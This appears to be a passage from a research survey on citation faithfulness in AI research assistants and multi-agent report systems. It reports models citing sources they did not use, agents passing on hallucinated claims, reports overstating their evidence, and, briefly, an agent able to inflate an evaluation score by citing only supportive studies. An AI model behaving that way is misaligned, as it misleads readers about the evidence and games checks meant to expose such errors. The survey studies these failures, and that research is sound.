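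If the journal corrected the paper's figure to 3 °C, a model that relied on the paper would write 3 °C, but one that relied on its memory would still write 2 °C and might still cite the paper, which would no longer support that figure.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one. For a citation to be faithful, the model must have received the document, and the document must both support the statement and have causally influenced it. They use the term "post-rationalization" for answering from memory and then finding a source that fits. In their example, a model could answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a page that says so, or a page about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

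Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere designed to answer from documents. They collected its answers to real user questions and took short cited phrases from them, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added these phrases to other documents, without adding any supporting facts, and asked the questions again. When the model repeated the original phrase, it cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

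These figures show that the model matches words when it chooses citations. The researchers planted the text to provoke this behaviour, so the figures are not everyday error rates. They also don't prove that the answers came from memory, because the model may have taken "Emperor penguin" from a good source and then cited the altered document as well.

#### Measuring how often answers come from memory

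Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and its documents, replaced it throughout the documents with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had followed the documents, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

Researchers changed documents about the Seljuk Empire to say that it began in 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct date, 1037, but cited two of the changed documents, which did not support it. When the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model wrote that the phone came out on 29 June 1967, which is false but matches the source it cited.

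| Model | Answers from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

The models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited a source for 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as for their other answers. Readers could therefore infer almost nothing from a citation about where an answer came from.

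The percentages depend on how implausible the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the date was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Refusing to repeat an impossible date is reasonable, so the smaller changes probably give the better estimate. Qwen2.5-14B sometimes gave the false date with a warning. For example, its answer that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029 included a note that the date might be an error in the documents.

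A model was more likely to ignore the documents when it already knew a fact, but it usually followed them anyway. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any documents, yet when the documents contradicted these values, it followed the documents in 191 cases. Prior knowledge doesn't necessarily make citations worse, either. On MuSiQue, Buchmann and Gurevych found that models cited more of the needed documents for questions whose content had probably appeared in their training data.

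Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory with small models trained to judge entailment, but these did no better than chance. The researchers argue that such checks must fail because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with it. That argument is sound for ordinary use, but it does not explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true number from the documents. All 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from memory contradicted the passages they cited, so a good checker should have rejected them, but the small models missed the mismatched numbers.

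A reader who wants to confirm a single fact usually needs only a correct citation, even if the model got the fact elsewhere. Whether the model used the cited source matters more for figures that change, such as prices or death tolls, because a model that relies on memory can give an old figure and link to a source with the new one. It also matters to anyone who takes a long list of citations as evidence that the system weighed those sources before reaching its conclusion.

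### Citing during or after writing

A system that searches for new sources only after writing cannot give faithful citations, though it may find better support. Saxena and colleagues compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, using eight methods, nearly all of them run on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows results for the most elaborate method of each kind. Coverage is the share of known correct citations that appear in the answer, and correctness is citation F1.

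| Test set | During: coverage | During: correctness | After: coverage | After: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 77% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off, in which adding citations after writing gives higher coverage and citing during writing is more accurate. The table shows a clear trade-off only on FEVER, where citing during writing was 17 percentage points more correct but had 47 points lower coverage. On ALCE, citing afterwards was better on both measures, and on REASONS the two approaches were almost equal. Citing afterwards was also faster on all four datasets, taking 6 seconds per question on ALCE compared with 17 seconds for citing during writing.

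Human graders also slightly preferred adding citations afterwards. Averaged over all methods and test sets, they judged that the sources backed every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers with citations written along with the text. Invented or out-of-collection sources appeared in 37% of answers with citations added afterwards and 41% of the others.

Timing is probably not the main cause of these differences. The two methods in the table also retrieve and check evidence differently. With simpler retrieval methods, the gap on FEVER shrinks. Citing during writing reaches 70% coverage and 77% correctness, while citing afterwards reaches 75% and 67%. Adding retrieval had a larger effect than changing the timing. On FEVER, it raised correctness from 27% to 77% for citing during writing and from 21% to 67% for citing afterwards.

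Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same words, but when models cited during writing on FEVER, coverage was 27% and recall was 88%. When they cited afterwards on ALCE, correctness was 88% without retrieval and 34% with it, and the paper doesn't explain why. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes work and citing during writing for strict checks of individual claims. The safer conclusion is that developers should improve retrieval first and then test both approaches on their own task.

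### Choosing the evidence separately

Selecting passages before writing should reduce unsupported citations, but the method can work badly with a small model. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested Slobodkin and colleagues' select-first method on ALCE using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The method's average citation F1 was 23.6%, compared with 35.3% for simply asking the model to cite. A small model may struggle with the extra steps, and this one test does not show how well the method would work with a stronger model.

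Shortening the sources can also improve citations but make answers less correct. In the same comparison, giving the model extracted snippets instead of full passages raised average citation F1 from 35.3% to 48.5%, but lowered the average correctness score from 22.1 to 11.6. Snippets are easier to cite because they contain less, but they may leave out part of the answer.

Another option is to let the model write normally and use several signals to choose the sources. Buchmann and Gurevych score each document in three ways: how likely the model was to cite it, how much attention the model paid to it, and how well it matches the text in a search. They combine these in a weighted sum:

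score(*d*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>1</sub>(*d*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>(*d*) + … + *b*

Here each *M*<sub>i</sub> is one method's score for document *d*, and the weights *w*<sub>i</sub> and the constant *b* come from examples with known evidence. The system cites the documents with the highest scores.

The full combination improved average citation scores on six models by at least 5% in relative terms over the models' own citations. Attention helps most with documents that contain the answer, while search is better at finding the earlier documents in a chain. The attention scores require access to the model's internals, so someone using a closed commercial model could combine only the other signals.

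### Training a model to cite

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train a model without human labels by testing what happens when they remove the cited text. Suppose a model writes a statement *r* from a context *C* and cites the sentences *E*. A good citation should have two properties:

- It is necessary: without *E*, the model becomes less likely to write *r*. The measure is log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*).
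- It is sufficient: with *E* alone, the model remains likely to write *r*. The measure is log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*).

When the two are added, the terms for the full context cancel, which leaves the reward:

reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

Suppose the model writes the sentence about July temperatures with probability 0.5 when it sees only the cited passage and 0.01 when it sees everything except that passage. The reward is ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. If the model already knows the fact, the second probability might be 0.4, which gives a reward of only 0.2 for the same good citation. The method therefore gives little guidance when a model already remembers the answer. Abbas and colleagues similarly found that measures based on removing passages could only weakly distinguish between answers recalled from memory and answers based on the documents.

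Chuang and colleagues first used the reward to choose among ten candidate citations for each statement. This raised the average citation F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model from 73.8% to 77.5%. They then trained the model on about 2,000 examples to prefer the better citations. Using both methods raised the score to 79.1%. The training hardly changed how often the answers were right.

However, the reward can teach the model to cite more text instead of citing better, because the best candidates tended to cite slightly more. In one test, precision was 82.3% when the researchers corrected for length and 62.9% when they didn't. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 also lowered F1 on the same test from 71.5% to 64.4% and nearly doubled the average citation length.

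An ordinary language model represents a citation marker such as "[3]" as a generic symbol with only a weak link to the third document. The C2-Cite method instead represents the marker as the average of the representations of all the words in that document. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be a citation. If so, the system compares the model's current state with each document's average and cites the closest match.

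On ALCE, the best version reached an average citation F1 of 53.2%, compared with 50.3% for the best earlier method. Removing the document averages lowered F1 on one of the three question sets from 75.3% to 48.8%. But an average can still blur differences between documents on the same subject, such as two studies of street temperatures with opposite results.

Training a model to cite can also make its answers less accurate. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on the same data with and without citations, the version trained without them gave more correct answers. They suggest that citation markers disrupt patterns the model learned earlier. C2-Cite avoided this loss in their tests, but developers who train a model to cite should measure the accuracy of both its citations and its answers.

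### Returning the exact passage

Even a well-trained model will cite some sources wrongly, so it helps to make errors easy to see. Anthropic's citation feature returns the text of each cited passage along with a pointer to it. Software supplies the quotation, so the model can't misquote the source. A reader checking the sentence about July afternoons would see the exact sentence from Lindqvist and Hale's paper and notice if it was about nights.

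Chuang and colleagues tested the feature with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025. Its average citation F1 was 81.3%, slightly above the 79.1% of their own, much smaller model. On questions that require combining several documents, its precision was 94.1% but its recall was only 61.9%. The passages it cited were nearly always relevant but often did not fully support the answer, much as in CITECONTROL.

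How the software splits a document also affects how useful the citations are. In this test, the feature did not split Chinese text properly, and citations ran to about 800 tokens, too long to help a reader much, until the researchers split the text themselves.

Anthropic (2025) introduced its citation feature with a promise of references to the exact passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". But a reference cannot show that the answer came from the cited passage. The feature also does not ensure that every claim has a citation, and Anthropic advises developers who extract data from documents to check in their own code that each extracted value has at least one citation.

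## Errors passed between the agents of a research system

A model working alone can cite the wrong document even when the right one is in its context. In a system of several agents, the agent that writes the report may never see the document and may instead work from another agent's notes, which are often based on a third agent's summary. Each rewriting can change a claim or separate it from its source.

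### Who does what

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three such systems: NVIDIA's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench. They name their parts differently but share three roles:

- A searcher reduces the pages that a search returns to extracts or short summaries.
- A researcher turns this material into notes with citations.
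- An orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the final report.

AI-Q also has a planner, which outlines the report. In MS-Agent, a reporter drafts the chapters and the orchestrator edits them.

Suppose the searcher reduces Lindqvist and Hale's paper on street trees to two sentences. The researcher merges these with extracts from two other pages into a paragraph that ends with three citation markers. The orchestrator reads many such paragraphs and writes, "Tree-lined streets are about 2 °C cooler", with a single marker. This sentence omits the time of day the figure applies to, and the orchestrator had to guess which of the three citations supported the figure.

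Citation markers also change as notes pass between agents. Each AI-Q researcher numbers its own sources, so [3] can refer to different pages in different notes, and the orchestrator has to renumber the sources. MS-Agent's agents cite each other's notes by code, and readers can't use these codes until they are turned back into web addresses.

Developers accept these risks because a team can read more than one agent can. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes an internal Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. The test measured research in general, not citations. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* compares handoffs between agents to a game of telephone, because each one loses some detail, and advises developers to start with a single agent.

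### The arithmetic of handoffs

If a citation goes through three handoffs, and each keeps it intact 90% of the time, the share that survives is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. This assumes independent errors, meaning that a citation that survives one handoff is neither more nor less likely to survive the next. If all three handoffs would break the same difficult tenth of the citations, 90% survive. If each breaks a different tenth, only 70% do.

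Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use the same kind of product to work out when to split a task among agents, and they also state that they assume independence. A single agent loses nothing in handoffs, but it makes more errors as its context fills up. In their illustration, an agent working through a ledger one transaction at a time has about a 1% chance of failing at the first step, 5% at the 22nd and 19% at the 100th, while a handoff to a fresh agent adds about a 2% chance of failure. One agent is therefore better for a short ledger, and several are better for a long one. They then measured both effects on a real ledger task with one model and predicted that a chain of agents doing five steps each would do better than a single agent beyond ten steps. The chain did do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they tested.

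Losses also add up when a model keeps editing one document. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 edits. That is equivalent to a constant loss of about 1.4% per edit, but the errors were sparse and severe, so a few edits may have caused most of the damage.

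Summarising a summary seems to be worse than summarising once. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026, not the Liu who measured verifiability) had models play 56 small games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The chain of eight did about as well as the single agent had done after four rounds. When each writer could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little.

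The percentages from these games don't carry over to research reports, because the players had to work out the rules over several rounds, whereas a citation only needs to be copied. The remedy might still help, because an orchestrator that can consult the source text could restore what a note left out.

### Testing one agent against its own inputs

Ordinary citation recall compares the finished report with the original sources. It can show that a sentence lacks support, but not which agent caused this. Hirsch and colleagues therefore test each agent's sentences against what that agent received. The test takes the inputs as correct, so an agent that faithfully repeats someone else's mistake passes. For each sentence, a model judge (GPT-5 mini) goes through these steps:

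1. It copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. Software confirms that the passages are word for word, and a further check decides whether they support the whole sentence together. If they don't, the error is a hallucination.
2. It works out which citations belong to each passage and sets aside the passages that have none. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
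3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence as well. If these no longer support the sentence, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence is correct.

Suppose the orchestrator's notes contain three claims: the 2 °C difference, cited to Lindqvist and Hale; the population of the largest town, cited to a census page; and a remark that shaded streets are quieter, with no source. If the orchestrator writes "4 °C" instead of "2 °C", that is a hallucination. If it repeats the remark about noise, it relies on uncited input. If it gives the 2 °C difference without a citation, that is uncited output. If it puts the temperature difference and the population in one sentence but cites only the paper, the citations are insufficient.

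"Hallucination" in this test means only that the agent added something its inputs don't contain. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator included details about food safety and Japanese consumers that weren't in any of the notes it received, but some of those details were in the page it cited. The page may have been in the model's training data.

In the last step, if a passage cites two sources and the orchestrator keeps only one, the judge discards the passage, even if the remaining source is enough by itself. An agent can therefore fail for dropping a redundant citation.

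Extracts need a different check, since each comes from a single known page. The judge decides whether the full page supports the extract, because taking a sentence out of context can change its meaning.

To validate the method, four graduate students classified 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two of them judged each sentence, and a third settled any disagreement. The automatic verdict matched the final human label in 76% of cases (kappa 0.62), and the first two annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.71. Because about one in four automatic verdicts differed from the human label, classification errors could explain a gap of a few points between two agents, but a gap of forty points would be hard to attribute to them. Nobody ran the same check on the other two systems.

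### Error rates by role

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 English tasks from DeepResearch Bench and sampled up to ten sentences or extracts per agent for each task.

| System | Agent | Model | Outputs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-Q** | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| | Searcher, summaries of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% |
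| | Searcher, extracts from one page | Tavily search service | 3.8% |
| **MS-Agent** | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| | Searcher, summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| | Searcher, extracts from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| **TrajectoryKit** | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |
| | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
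| | Searcher, summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |

Agents that handle one page at a time are mostly reliable, with error rates from 0.9% to 6.4%, although the rate was 14.9% with the small gpt-oss-20b. Errors are more common when an agent combines pages. AI-Q's search service returns extracts from up to three pages along with one summary of them all. The extracts were wrong 3.8% of the time and the summaries 62.0%.

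The researcher agent in AI-Q has the highest error rate of the system's agents, and 79% of its errors were hallucinations. More than half of the sentences in its notes therefore contained something that its inputs did not support. Hallucinations made up only 31% of the errors in the sampled sentences from AI-Q's orchestrator, and none of the errors in those from MS-Agent's orchestrator. The rest of the orchestrators' errors were citation errors.

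### Tracing an error to its origin

A bad sentence in a researcher's note harms the reader only if it reaches the report. To find out which ones do, Hirsch and colleagues first measured ordinary citation recall on the finished reports. They checked citations against the page text each system had saved while working, which avoids the problems of downloading pages again. They ignored any cited URL the system had never retrieved. Recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

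MS-Agent's figure is low partly because its reports sometimes cite internal notes by code. The researchers dropped these citations because readers can't follow them. Software could probably convert many of the codes back into web addresses, so this part of the problem should be easy to fix.

For each unsupported sentence in the final report, the method first checks the sentence against the inputs of the agent that wrote it. If those inputs don't support the sentence, the method attributes the error to that agent and stops. If they do, it moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passages and checks their sentences in the same way, until it finds an error or reaches an original page.

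One AI-Q report said that the US Space Force planned to put its data on objects near the Moon into shared databases, and it linked to three real articles about the Space Force. The plan was hallucinated in a search summary, and none of the retrieved pages mentioned it. The researcher took the claim from that summary, and the orchestrator took it from the researcher's note and kept the citations. Both agents passed when their output was checked against their input.

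Rewriting can also make a made-up claim harder to spot. In another case, a researcher agent invented a scheduling feature for Google's cloud software, with commands to type, and cited the official documentation. Anyone who tried the commands would have found the mistake at once. The orchestrator replaced them with a general remark about scheduled limits, which sounds plausible and is much harder to check.

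Such chains are a minority of AI-Q's errors. Of the errors in its final reports, 84.7% were traced to the orchestrator, 14.8% to the researchers and 0.4% to the search summaries. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator accounted for 52.6% and the reporter for 47.4%. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator accounted for all the errors.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the failures start with the orchestrator, even though its own error rate of 30.9% is less than half the researcher's. Everything the orchestrator writes goes into the report, but it leaves out or replaces many of the researchers' sentences. With a recall of 58.7%, about 41 of every 100 report sentences that need a citation lack full support. If 84.7% of these failures start with the orchestrator, that makes about 35 sentences, close to the 31 expected from its own error rate. The other six or so come from earlier agents. The same calculation works less well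 for MS-Agent, where it gives 38 sentences against an expected 17.

The tracing rule also inflates the orchestrator's share of the errors, because it works backwards and stops at the first fault. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then loses the citation, the rule counts only the orchestrator's error. Repairing the orchestrator would expose some of these hidden errors, so it wouldn't remove the full 84.7%.

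An error inherited from an earlier agent can also send the research in the wrong direction. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for planned steps that relied on an earlier hallucination. These were rare, making up at most 1.8% of steps in the five agents whose plans they could see. Errors that led to others tended to come early. In Gemini's and OpenAI's research agents, more than 57% of them occurred in the first third of the process.

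### Two repairs

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on all 50 English tasks. In one, they replaced the researcher's notes with the extracts from the pages that the notes had cited, and gave these to the orchestrator, because the extracts were far more reliable. In the other, they added one instruction not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
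|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The original scores 64.5% here and 58.7% above because the larger test includes 30 more tasks.

Both changes raised recall by about five points without lowering the quality of the reports. That gain is not much larger than the standard errors of three to four points on each figure, so the published averages alone don't rule out chance. Since all versions answered the same questions, comparing them task by task might give a firmer result. Using extracts raised precision by 6.5 points, a somewhat more convincing gain, though an extract can leave out a qualification.

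A second trace of the errors, done after the instruction was added, gives some evidence that it worked as intended. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. But citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60%, so reliance on uncited input and insufficient citations made up a larger share than before. The orchestrator may have started citing something for every sentence without always citing enough. The researchers' share of the errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, which would be expected if the orchestrator's mistakes had previously hidden some of theirs.

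A separate agent can also check the citations at the end. According to Anthropic, this works well because a checker needs little of the earlier context, so less can be lost in the handoff. When a checker fails, it is usually because it approved the work after a superficial test, so Anthropic recommends telling it exactly what to check. The error rates above are for an earlier design of NVIDIA's AI-Q. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a newer version in which a dedicated writer, rather than the orchestrator, normally produces the final report and software checks the citations by default.

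### Stronger models or better design

Hirsch and colleagues think the type of error that dominates depends more on the strength of the model than on the system's design. The three systems give their agents similar roles, but where a strong model wrote the final text, most errors were citation errors. TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, and 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations, typically a precise statistic attached to a real page that doesn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on general quality, so a reader could easily miss the problem.

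This observation comes from three systems that also differ in other ways, and the researchers say they did not test it under controlled conditions. In one comparison, TrajectoryKit's small model had an error rate of 14.9% when summarising single pages, while MS-Agent's GPT-5 nano had a rate of only 0.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to the model. But TrajectoryKit summarises up to 200,000 characters at a time, while MS-Agent cuts pages off at 50,000 and doesn't summarise very short ones. The longer task may explain part of the gap.

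TrajectoryKit runs the same model in every role, but its error rate rises from 14.9% for page summaries to 50.0% for research notes and 92.5% for the final report. Since the model doesn't change, the task given to each agent must affect the error rate a great deal.

*GeoFaham*, a multi-agent system for geographic analysis after disasters, originally ran on GPT-4o. Using a stronger model only for the orchestrator's planning raised the overall score from 0.808 to 0.914, about 70% of the gain from upgrading every role (*GeoFaham*, 2026). *OptAgent* (2026), a study of building management, tested 25 pairings of orchestrator and specialist models and also found that accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator. Neither study measured citations.

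Zhan and colleagues kept the design of Salesforce's research agent but replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for 20 queries. Their figure for errors spreading late in the process barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%, and they concluded that the pattern comes from the workflow. However, the figure appears to describe only when errors spread, so GPT-5 may still have made far fewer errors.

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and varied how much text it received from each source. When the limit rose from 400 to 1,500 characters per source, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. A better design can therefore improve citations without a better model. For a developer who can afford only one strong model, the orchestrator looks like the best place for it, preferably with access to the source text as well as the notes.

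## Conclusions stronger than the sources allow

A report can mislead even when every citation is accurate, because its main conclusion is often one that no source states. Suppose the street tree report cites three studies. Lindqvist and Hale found that streets with trees were 2 °C cooler on July afternoons. Another team found that pale paving made streets 1 °C cooler. A study of a windy coastal town found that trees made no difference. The report describes and links each result correctly, so all three citations would pass a check. But it then concludes, "Trees and pale paving together will cool any town's streets by 3 °C," which the studies don't support, separately or together.

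A report can reasonably draw conclusions that go beyond its individual sources. A town council that asks whether to plant trees wants an answer, rather than a list of findings to interpret for itself. But the answer has to fit all the evidence, including the evidence from the coastal town. Most citation checks can't show whether it does, because they compare one sentence with the sources cited for it and usually return a yes or a no.

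### Three ways to overstate the evidence

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, give smoothing a more exact definition. A claim is smoothed if

- it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence taken together;
- some of that evidence supports at least part of the conclusion; and
- the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

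A statistic that the model simply made up is therefore not smoothed, because no evidence supports any part of it.

The researchers describe three recurring patterns, and the sentence about trees and paving contains all of them. First, it combines findings that nobody has tested together. The 3 °C figure adds two separate results, but paving in the shade of a tree has less sunlight to reflect, so the combined effect could well be smaller. In a real case, a report claimed that three techniques for making AI models more efficient would, used together, keep even the largest models fast. Each technique had improved efficiency in some setting, but no source had tested all three together, and each can add some computation of its own.

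A report can overstate its sources by applying a limited finding too broadly. One report stated that models based on self-attention, a method of relating the parts of an input to each other, need "substantially fewer parameters" and are less prone to overfitting (memorising the training examples). Its sources showed advantages for some image models in particular comparisons, but they also showed that self-attention models often have as many parameters as the alternatives, or more, and can overfit more when data is scarce.

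Writing "will" when the evidence leaves a question open presents that question as settled. Singha Roy and colleagues call this premature closure. Their example is a report on federated distillation, which lets institutions such as hospitals train models together without pooling their data. The report claimed that the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the cited sources, performance still falls as these differences grow, and attacks on privacy remain possible. Human authors use similar language when they overstate. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures exaggeration in scientific papers, the more overstated claims contained more words such as "will", "fully" and "completely".

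### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy and colleagues built SmoothScore to measure smoothing. It compares each main conclusion with the full text of every document the report cites. GPT-5-mini carries out the first four steps and GPT-5 does the scoring.

1. **Extract the conclusions.** The model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words. It must keep any nearby qualification, since a claim without its "except in windy places" would look bolder than it is.
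2. **Collect evidence.** A support agent goes through each cited document and copies out passages that back the claim. A skeptic agent goes through the same documents for passages that a doubtful reader would raise. It labels each one as a counterargument, as confirmation of a limit that the claim already admits, or as a success for a rival approach.
3. **Find the aspects.** For each document, the model proposes topics that bear on the claim, such as "time of day" or "type of climate". It then merges the proposals from all the documents into one list of aspects.
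4. **Sort the evidence.** The model files each passage under the aspect it discusses, whichever side it supports. Findings about the same part of the claim then stand next to each other.
5. **Score the claim.** The judge receives the question *q*, the claim *c*, its aspects *T* and all the evidence *E*, and returns a score σ:

σ = *J*(*q*, *c*, *T*, *E*), a whole number from 1 to 5

The score corresponds to the smallest change that would make the claim faithful to the evidence.

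| Score | Change needed | What is wrong with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing that affects the conclusion |
| 2 | Add a caveat | It leaves out a minor condition or exception |
| 3 | Revise | It is too broad or too certain, but its main direction holds |
| 4 | Recast | It gives a clear answer where the evidence is mixed or much narrower |
| 5 | Replace | Its central point doesn't follow from the evidence |

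Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of at least 3 as material smoothing, because a reader would draw a materially different conclusion from the corrected claim. They classify a score of at least 4 as severe.

The judge is supposed to weigh the passages rather than count them. One report predicted that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers software can check, would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The two agents found 61 passages in favour and 77 against. The claim still scored 2, because most of the objections concerned limits that a method can have and still become mainstream, such as high costs and tasks with no reliable checker.

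An important limitation of SmoothScore is that all its evidence comes from documents that the report cites. If the street tree report had not cited the study of the coastal town, the skeptic agent could not have found it, and the claim about "any town" would probably have scored better. An agent writing a report could therefore improve its score by citing only studies that support its claims.

### Results for seven systems

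Singha Roy and colleagues tested four models with web search and three dedicated research agents, two of which (DR Tulu and QUEST) are open-source. The 125 questions came from four benchmarks, and each system's reports yielded about 760 to 840 conclusions. For two of the benchmarks, the researchers kept only open-ended questions that needed a wide reading of the literature. The results therefore apply to questions that require synthesis and would probably be lower for simple look-ups.

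The table gives the lowest and highest result for each system across the four benchmarks.

| System | Average score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
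| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Luna had the lowest share of materially smoothed claims of any system on any benchmark, at 22.6% on DeepResearch Bench II. On ResearcherBench, the largest of the four benchmarks, a typical report had about seven main conclusions. Around two of these scored 3 or more in a report by Luna, four in one by Sonnet 5 and six in one by Gemini's agent. Outright failures, meaning claims that scored 5, were rare. Only QUEST had more than about 3% on any benchmark, and its highest figure was 7%.

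Gemini's agent also wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents, about 39 per report on ResearcherBench compared with Luna's nine. This could make its score look worse than it should, because the skeptic agent has more text to object to. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more (*r* = 0.59), but within a single system, the number of citations made almost no difference overall. Sol smoothed somewhat more in reports with more citations (ρ = 0.27), while DR Tulu smoothed somewhat less (ρ = −0.19). QUEST cited few documents and still did badly. Citing more documents therefore probably explains only a small part of Gemini's result.

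Singha Roy and colleagues also noticed more smoothing when agents were asked to pick a winner. Luna, for example, was asked which approach was more promising for models that handle both text and images: treating images as sequences of tokens, or using diffusion, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. Luna chose tokens, a claim that scored 4 because several of the documents it had cited showed diffusion or mixed designs doing better. When asked for an overview of a topic, agents similarly stretched a single finding to cover the whole field. Users could reduce the pressure to pick a winner by asking under what conditions each option works better, though the researchers didn't test this.

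### How reliable the scores are

Two of the researchers scored 73 claims with the judge's rubric, without knowing which system had written each claim. Their scores were identical 58% of the time and within one point 96% of the time. GPT-5's scores were almost as close to one researcher's, with 56% identical and 93% within one point.

The agreement is weaker at the threshold that matters most. Of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, that annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% and judged that the other 38% had at most a minor omission. The percentages in the table may therefore be too high, but simply multiplying them by 0.62 wouldn't correct them, because the annotator may also have given 3 or more to some claims that GPT-5 scored lower. Both annotators helped write the study, and outside experts might have drawn the line elsewhere.

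GPT-5 also seems to exaggerate the differences between systems. The hand-scored claims came from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini Deep Research.

| Scorer | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four scorers ranked the systems in the same order, but the gap between Luna and Gemini's agent was 0.75 points for the annotator and 1.33 for GPT-5. The choice of judge affects the absolute scores even more. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Luna's average was close to the threshold for material smoothing.

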